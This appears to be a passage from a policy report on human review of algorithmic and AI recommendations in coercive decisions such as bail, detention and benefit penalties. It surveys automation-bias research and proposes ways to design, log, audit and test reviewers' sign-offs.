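The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 percent said they did so to a significant extent. Two percent reported no oversight.

The ICO found in 2026 that many recruiters who claimed that people made their hiring decisions had no meaningful human involvement in them, which is a good reason to distrust such answers. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the survey covered many uses of AI that do not involve decisions about people. But an employer can sincerely believe that its managers decide whom to interview when those managers see only the applicants the software has not filtered out. Hiring is not coercive, but a police force describing its own procedures could easily make the same mistake.

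### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers can plant the errors themselves. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites randomised evidence that doctors defer to a language model even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Half received sound advice from a language model on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three.

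The first group's diagnostic score averaged 85 percent and the second group's 73 percent. That difference understates the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's advice was correct. If both groups did equally well on the cases with correct advice, the second group must have scored about 62 percent on the others, about 23 points lower than doctors who had correct advice on the same cases.

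All of these doctors had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Training alone therefore did not solve the problem, although the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done. Still, a score of 62 percent means that the doctors often reached the right answer despite the wrong advice, so their review was clearly useful. A hospital's software would presumably be wrong much less than half the time, but doctors may find rarer errors harder to notice.

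A reviewer can also lose the skill needed to disagree. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who had been using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too, but it suggests that an override rate measured in a system's first year may not last.

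### Reviewers who pass on the system's discrimination

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect people from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such oversight works in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory system, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

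This is not very surprising, because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If a system marks down 30 women out of 100, each reviewer may see only one of them, with a plausible weakness in her application. A custody officer who reviews one risk score at a time would have the same difficulty. In later interviews, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override the system.

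*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three earlier Dutch experiments on whether people follow advice selectively. The experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, and found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

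A reviewer who corrects the software more readily for one ethnic group than for another adds their own prejudice to its errors. If the software wrongly rates both a Dutch and a Moroccan-Dutch man as high risk, the reviewer might correct only the Dutch man's rating. That correction would be accurate, but the two men would still receive unequal treatment.

But the pattern did not recur in the third study, of 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist biased advice, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In the Joint Research Centre's later study, professionals elsewhere did not reliably resist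 it.

### Dane County: judges who saw the score decided much as before

Most of these experiments used invented cases, but a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used real ones. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime.

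*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. On average, seeing it made little difference to the judge's decision or to what the arrested person did afterwards. The researchers found some evidence, which they described as only suggestive, that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

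In a further analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the assessment did not make the judge's bail decisions significantly more accurate. They also estimated that the assessment alone would have done worse than the judge.

The trial is good evidence that a score does not always override the reader's judgment. It is less encouraging about the tool's usefulness, since a county gains little from a score that leaves decisions largely unchanged. The trial also covered only one county, and a judge conducting a hearing may be harder to sway than an official working through a queue of cases.

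Other researchers have found that a tool can help. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison, then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own. Every group became more accurate after seeing the tool's prediction. Students and professionals with relevant training, including people who use RisCanvi at work, did better than members of the public recruited online.

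The participants improved largely by moving towards the tool's predictions, so in this experiment more agreement meant better decisions. But the tool was a newer model than the one used in Catalan prisons. Singh and Castillo have since shown how many reoffenders the older model misses, and moving towards a worse tool's predictions would not have the same benefit.

### When overrides make decisions worse

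A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of careful review, even though rejecting a recommendation usually takes more effort than accepting it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

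A fair comparison between a judge and an algorithm has to hold the number of releases constant, because a judge who jails nearly everyone will see few released defendants miss court or commit a crime. Suppose each would release 80 out of 100 defendants. If 16 of the people the judge releases miss court or commit a crime, and only 12 of those chosen by the algorithm would have done so, the judge's overrides have led to four more failures without releasing any more people. The overrides have also kept some people in jail who were safer to release than those released instead.

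The remaining 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. Angelova and her colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. A judge who has just read about a murder by someone on bail may see danger in the next ten defendants. Overriding the algorithm in all ten cases would look like independent judgment, even if the judge was overreacting to the murder.

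The override rate is a poor target. If a police force told its officers to reject at least 10 percent of recommendations, most could easily comply, and their decisions might get worse. Immigration officers in New York often departed from the Risk Classification Assessment, yet they detained nearly everyone. In EU passenger screening, by contrast, the high rejection rate was probably a good sign, because so many matches were plainly wrong.

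The evidence doesn't show that most judges should simply follow the algorithm. In Dane County, the judge did better than the assessment. The two studies involved different courts, tools and measures, so both results may be right, and neither shows what would happen with another tool in another court.

These studies also assess decisions mainly by what released people go on to do, but a judge may have other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges sentencing defendants in Virginia were often lenient with young people, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. A judge may agree with the predicted risk and still think that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. If the defendant reoffends, the override will count as a mistake in a study of predictions, even though the judge knew the risk and the law may have allowed the judge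 to take it.

An override rate is of little use without a record of why reviewers disagreed with the system and what happened afterwards. When a person is detained, that record is incomplete, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He thinks such policies also do harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can answer objections to its software by promising that a human will make the final decision, and that person can be blamed when something goes wrong.

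AlgorithmWatch reports that a Catalan prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi rating, because judges consider that the prison administration, not the algorithm, makes the decision. The Home Office defends IPIC by stressing that it only makes recommendations. Both positions may be formally correct, but they draw attention away from the software without showing that anyone corrects it.

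Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency says they will. The public could then review the proposal, and elected representatives would have to approve it. *El Estado algorítmico*, a study of VioGén and RisCanvi, shares his doubts and argues that the AI Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice. It instead calls for a "reserve of humanity" that would bring human deliberation back into public decisions.

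One reply is that the evidence has become more mixed since Green wrote. The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, a minority of the bail judges improved on their algorithm, and the doctors in the language-model trial often resisted bad advice. Some people can evidently oversee these tools well in some conditions. Green could accept this, since his proposal asks agencies to show that their own reviewers can do so.

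A second reply is that accountability and the chance to be heard would be good reasons to keep the human even if the human did not change the error rate, though a doctor who follows every score without question provides neither.

It is also hard to prove that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools. VioGén and RisCanvi predate the AI Act by more than ten years, so its oversight rule cannot have led agencies to adopt them. The rule may still help keep them in use, because a government that has appointed and trained its overseers can say it has complied.

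Green's argument is strongest against a rule that allows an otherwise doubtful tool on the condition that a human reviews its output. It has less force against a law like the Mental Health Act, which required doctors to judge each case long before anyone offered them software. A better response to weak oversight than removing that requirement is to demand evidence, as Green does. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach when it expected the prison service, not Jeffrey Ewert, to investigate whether its risk tools worked. Before putting the software on the ward, a hospital would then have to show that its doctors can still recognise a wrong recommendation.

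### The missing evidence on detention and compulsory treatment

A hospital would currently struggle to show this. Madeira and colleagues note that direct evidence on automation bias in psychiatry is still limited, and they call for research into how AI affects coercive interventions. There appears to be no published field study of how often doctors reject an AI recommendation to detain a patient, or how often second-opinion doctors reject a treatment plan proposed by software.

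The nearest evidence concerns voluntary treatment. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Machine-learning recommendations did not make their choices significantly more accurate. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians did worse than they had without one. Doctors might take more care over a detention, because an unnecessary month on a locked ward is usually harder to put right than an antidepressant that doesn't suit a willing patient, but nobody has measured whether they do.

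Doctors may be better reviewers than prison validators, because a doctor must examine the patient before recommending detention and may learn things that were unavailable to the software, such as that the patient's sister has agreed to stay for the week. The best bail judges seem to have benefited from this kind of information.

Fear of blame may push doctors the other way. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom said they practised defensively because they worried about liability, though the result may not hold across Europe. If a doctor sends home a patient with a "high" score and the patient dies, there will probably be an inquiry into why the doctor ignored the score, whereas usually nobody finds out that a detained patient would have been safe at home.

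Doctors may reject low scores much more readily than high ones, and a single override rate would hide this. Suppose doctors in a hospital receive 500 low scores and 500 high ones, and override 95 of the low scores but only five of the high ones. A patient with a high score then has only a 1 percent chance that the doctor will override it, even though the overall rate of 10 percent could suggest that the doctors exercise independent judgment.

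Researchers would also find it hard to tell which of these overrides were right. If the doctors detained 95 patients whom the software had rated as low risk, and none of them came to harm, the detentions may have prevented harm or may have been unnecessary. The bail researchers could partly avoid this problem because similar defendants came before judges who released different proportions of them. Detention decisions involve two doctors and an approved mental health professional, so the effect of one person's judgment would be harder to isolate.

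For compulsory medication, it is unclear how often second-opinion doctors change treatment plans written by colleagues. If they changed 5 percent of the plans drafted by software, they might be deferring to the software. But they might change colleagues' plans just as rarely, in which case the problem would be the older one of deference to colleagues, which Lord Justice Simon Brown criticised in *Wilkinson*.

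## Setting up a sign-off and testing it

An organisation that wants its sign-offs on coercive decisions to reflect real judgment has to design the reviewers' work and then test whether they catch mistakes. Researchers have tested some measures, mostly on students, crowdworkers or doctors reading written cases, and the results may not apply in a custody suite. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in experiments where experts did something close to their own jobs. Other measures are supported only by reasoning, including many in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

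### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

The software can show its recommendation when the reviewer opens the case or only after the reviewer has recorded a view. Showing it later should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI generally improved their results. But its estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and wrong advice overturned a correct assessment at a rate of about 7 percent.

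The order made less difference in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 American doctors. One group saw the AI's opinion at the start, and the other answered first. The AI-first group scored 85 percent on diagnostic cases and the other group 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took roughly a minute to a minute and a half longer per case.

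People can also hold too firmly to their first judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos rarely changed their own ratings, even when the AI was right.

Accuracy doesn't settle the choice, so for coercive decisions the better reason to record a view before seeing the software's recommendation is that it leaves evidence. If a custody sergeant writes "release, address confirmed" at 14:02, sees the software's recommendation to detain at 14:05 and then detains the man, an auditor can ask what changed her mind. First views also show how often the software makes decisions worse. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reported that AI rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, which the researchers could measure because they had the doctors' first answers.

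The organisation should not show the reviewer's first view to the software until the software has produced its recommendation. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis had shifted towards what the doctor had written. The reviewer's first view is also less independent if it is based on a summary by the same software.

### Giving reasons for agreement as well as disagreement

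In many systems, including the Home Office's IPIC, reviewers have to give a reason only when they disagree. The law firm DLA Piper warns that in a busy office this can mean a tool meant to support decisions makes them in practice.

An experiment partly supports the warning. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Making disagreement more work can therefore deter careless overrides as well as good ones. This is a poor trade-off if the software is recommending detention, because someone is locked up each time a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation.

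Requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting suggestions worked better in a small trial. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students a mix of sound and flawed AI suggestions for improving their writing. Students who had to justify every choice adopted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among those who only had to choose. The two groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often.

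Many of the justifications were superficial, though, and the students had only eight suggestions to consider. An official who writes hundreds of reasons a month may well paste in the previous one. A short form could ask for one fact supporting the outcome and the best fact against it, and the software should not draft the answers. Such a form would be harder to fill in without opening the file, but this suggestion rests on reasoning rather than testing.

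### How much time each case gets

The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and rest periods after demanding decisions. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, also calls for a manageable caseload. Neither gives a number. If a case needs 20 minutes on average and a reviewer has seven working hours, the limit is 21 cases a day.

The main argument against a strict limit on each reviewer's caseload is that people in cells would wait longer for a review. A police force that sets a limit therefore also needs enough reviewers to stay within it without causing delays.

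In the pathology experiment, time pressure made experts rely more on the AI and end up further from the truth, although wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often. But having plenty of time doesn't guarantee care. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong. Locking the "approve" button for 20 minutes would therefore achieve little, since the reviewer could just wait.

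It may help to tell reviewers where the software usually goes wrong. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one figure in a draft caught 32 percent of the errors that researchers had planted. With three lookups it caught 48 percent, and with nine it caught them all, so the first lookup helped the most. The test did not measure human reviewers, but if they are similar, a reviewer who is short of time should start with the entries that the software most often gets wrong.

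### Who may override without penalty

Whoever signs the decision should be able to reject the recommendation without a manager's permission. Requiring permission could catch mistaken overrides, and the study of American bail judges found many, but checking only overrides teaches staff that agreement is the safe choice. A supervisor could instead review equal numbers of overrides and approvals afterwards.

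The EDPS recommends a tie-breaking process for when a reviewer disagrees with a system's high-confidence output, with senior management stepping in where necessary. This could suit a decision that anyone in the organisation may take. But where a statute specifies who must decide, such as a custody officer, a manager can only ask that person to reconsider.

The EDPS also wants reviewers to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. In practice, managers would have to leave override rates out of appraisals and avoid making staff work late to catch up after a difficult disagreement. All this rests on reasoning rather than experimental evidence, since nobody in these experiments risked their job by disagreeing with the AI.

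Rewards are not an obvious substitute. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate, but it made no consistent difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Attitudes mattered more, with participants who were sceptical of AI catching more of its errors. An organisation should therefore be wary of staffing its reviews entirely with volunteers who are enthusiastic about the software.

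### What to log and who should audit it

Regulators emphasise logging overrides, but every missed error is among the approvals. The log should cover both in the same detail:

- the reviewer's first view, and when they recorded it;
- the exact recommendation, any summary the reviewer saw, and the software version;
- the documents the reviewer opened, and any examination or conversation away from the screen;
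- the final decision, the reasons, and who or what wrote them;
- any later appeal, correction or harm.

Staff who know that the system counts opened documents may open them just to leave a record. The reasons they give are better evidence than the clicks, because an auditor can compare those reasons with the file.

The EDPS recommends using both internal and outside auditors, who would check a sample of perhaps 10 percent of the logs that includes different kinds of outcome. An internal auditor knows the work and costs less, while an outsider has less reason to protect the project. Houston's public crime laboratory offers a model for internal auditing. Its quality division is separate from the sections it tests and reports directly to executive management (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

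The auditor should decide each sampled case again without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The Houston laboratory does this with some firearms evidence, hiding the first examiner's conclusions from the second. An auditor who starts from the signed form can easily make the same mistake as the person who signed it.

### An invented example: 1,000 penalties a month

In an invented example, an agency's software recommends 1,000 benefit penalties a month, and an official has to decide on each one. Eighty of the recommendations (8 percent) are wrong because the person does not owe the penalty. Officials override 20 (2 percent).

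Even if every override is right, the reviewers miss 60 of the 80 errors, however carefully they work.

Some of the overrides are probably wrong too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Overrides of its advice introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one. If six of the agency's overrides were right and 14 wrong, it would penalise 74 people who owed nothing and let off 14 who owed a penalty. That makes 88 mistakes, compared with 80 without any review. The agency might still prefer this result, because wrongly penalising someone is usually worse than letting someone off.

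The agency can't get the 8 percent figure from its override log, but it can estimate the figure from a random audit that includes approvals. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends something similar for security checks, where staff search some of the people who have already passed, but warns that small numbers give imprecise estimates. If auditors re-examined 100 of the agency's 980 approvals and found six errors, all 980 could plausibly contain about 20 to 120 errors.

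### Testing reviewers with known errors

The agency also tests whether its reviewers can recognise a wrong recommendation. It gives them 30 closed or simulated cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong, and they catch nine, or 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 15 to 49 percent, so the reviewers probably miss more than half of errors like these.

The agency should also include cases with correct recommendations in the test, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 percent. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. At those rates, the agency's reviewers would object to about 35 of the 80 wrong penalties each month and to 92 of the 920 correct ones.

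The test can't show how often the software is wrong, because the agency chose how many errors to include. Nor does it show how reviewers would handle kinds of error it leaves out. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82 percent of misspelt figures but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules, so a test full of typing mistakes would probably make a review look better than it is.

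Thirty cases are also too few for comparing individuals or measuring a modest improvement. If reviewers caught 15 of 30 after a training course, up from nine, the increase could easily be due to chance. With 100 cases and the same 30 percent result, the interval would narrow to about 21 to 40 percent.

People may also try harder when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on samples they did not know were tests. Declared tests can still be informative. Readers in the UK's breast screening programme must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which issues sets of 60 cases twice a year, according to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023). In an earlier comparison of 447 readers, reported in the abstracts of the *British Society of Breast Radiology*, those who detected more cancers in real screening generally had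 higher test scores. No equivalent comparison appears to exist for people who sign coercive decisions.

The agency would learn more by running the test twice with different cases, once at the normal pace and once without a time limit. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors at the normal pace and 80 percent without a limit, they need smaller caseloads. If they catch 30 percent both times, more time won't help, and the agency should find out whether the reviewers lack training or the file lacks the information needed to spot the error.

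### Why errors must never go into live cases

A more realistic test would alter some of the recommendations reviewers receive during ordinary work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose such drills in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Under their proposal, a manager could time the drill to avoid emergencies, and investigators would correct any harm and debrief staff afterwards. They accept that in some settings, such as nuclear command, drills are too dangerous to run outside a separate training environment.

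Coercive decisions belong in that group. If reviewers catch 30 percent of errors, planting 30 in live cases would lead on average to 21 wrong decisions about real people. In a custody suite, 21 people might spend a night in a cell because of a recommendation the police knew to be false, and a debriefing afterwards would not undo that. An investigator who planned to step in before the decision took effect would be too late, because a sergeant's signature takes effect at once, and the false entry may already have reached another database.

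The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information and does not expressly limit it to fictional cases. An organisation with coercive powers should still use only fictional cases. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only where the test doesn't affect individuals.

A test can be both hidden and harmless, as in Houston. Between 2015 and 2018, the quality division put 973 fictional cases into the laboratory's normal queue, using invented names and obtaining the evidence from volunteers or suppliers. Analysts recognised only 51 as tests. Staff who left fingerprints for these cases appeared in the local database under false identities, and the division chose offences for which analysts would not search state or federal databases.

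The agency could do the same with fictional claimants, provided its system cannot send them a demand or share their records. This would be harder for a hospital, because a doctor cannot examine a fictional patient. The hospital could test how doctors read a file, or hire actors for an announced exercise, but neither would reproduce the conditions of an ordinary night on call.

### How failure looks in the logs

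Between tests, an auditor can use the logs to spot problems. Suppose one of the agency's reviewers approves two or three cases an hour until four o'clock and then 15 in the last 20 minutes of the day. She may have read the files earlier and entered all her decisions together, so the auditor should check when she opened each file. If she opened each one only seconds before approving the case, she can hardly have considered it.

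Identical reasons are another warning sign. If a reviewer gives "evidence supports the recommendation" as the reason for 180 of 240 approvals, those reasons contain nothing specific to any claimant. Some repetition is legitimate when the same rule applies to many people, but each set of reasons should still mention something particular to the case. If software drafted the reasons, varied wording is not evidence that the reviewer considered each case.

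The strongest sign that reviewers are not checking is a lack of overrides in cases affected by a known fault. Suppose the supplier reports that the software counted some people's income twice for one week, making 20 recommendations wrong. If reviewers had a 30 percent chance of noticing each error, the chance of missing all 20 would be less than one in 1,000. A log with no overrides in those cases is strong evidence that nobody was checking income. The agency's first duty is to reopen the 20 cases, but the fault also provides a realistic test of the reviewers without anyone planting an error.

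If a reviewer's first recorded view matches the software's recommendation in 99 percent of cases, even though 8 percent of the recommendations are wrong, she may be seeing the recommendation somewhere before she writes.

### What the review costs

At 20 minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes about 333 hours a month. If each reviewer has 140 working hours available, the agency needs 2.4 of them. Auditing and testing add a little more:

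| Work | Hours a month |
|---|---:|
| Reviewing 1,000 cases | 333 |
| Deciding 100 of them again in an audit | 33 |
| A 60-case test every three months | 7 |
| Total | 373 |

The total is equivalent to about 2.7 full-time staff. Official estimates are little help in planning for this. The ICO's draft impact assessment puts the cost of reading its guidance at £111 per organisation, but its table of costs has no figure for reviewers' time.

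Managers may object that this removes the savings that justified the software. Whether it does depends on how long officials used to spend on each case. At 45 minutes each, the same 1,000 cases took 750 hours, and the agency still saves half that time. At 20 minutes each, the agency saves no time, and the software is justified only if it improves the decisions.

Some savings come from detecting fraud rather than from reducing reviewers' time. The ICO cites a Department for Work and Pensions estimate that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Careful review would reduce that sum but not remove the benefit of finding the fraud.

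If the agency tried to save time by reviewing only the cases that software flags as doubtful, nobody would have considered the others, which is a legal problem. The agency would also miss errors of a kind the software can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in the American food assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60 percent of the real errors flagged to them, AI-targeted review alone met the error target in 17 jurisdictions. Combining it with ordinary review met the target in 24.

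Whether a 20-minute review is worthwhile also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the 80 errors, they prevent 24 wrong penalties, each of which takes about 14 hours of review to prevent. If better design doubles the catch rate, that falls to seven hours. The agency may still think this is too much, because it is the claimant who goes without rent money while the appeal is pending. The comparison is easier for detention, because someone wrongly held overnight loses more than seven hours.

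The objection is harder to answer if the software is more accurate than the reviewers. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which adding a human tended to lower performance where the AI was better on its own. An agency in that position might be paying 2.7 salaries to make its decisions slightly worse. The agency can improve the review or ask the legislature to let a computer decide, as Parliament did for many benefit decisions in 1998, but it can't have reviewers keep signing without exercising their own judgment.

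If the agency has cut caseloads and retrained the reviewers and they still catch only 30 percent of the errors, the problem is probably the software. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. With 80 wrong penalties a month and most of them missed in review, the agency should stop using the recommendations until the supplier has fixed the software.
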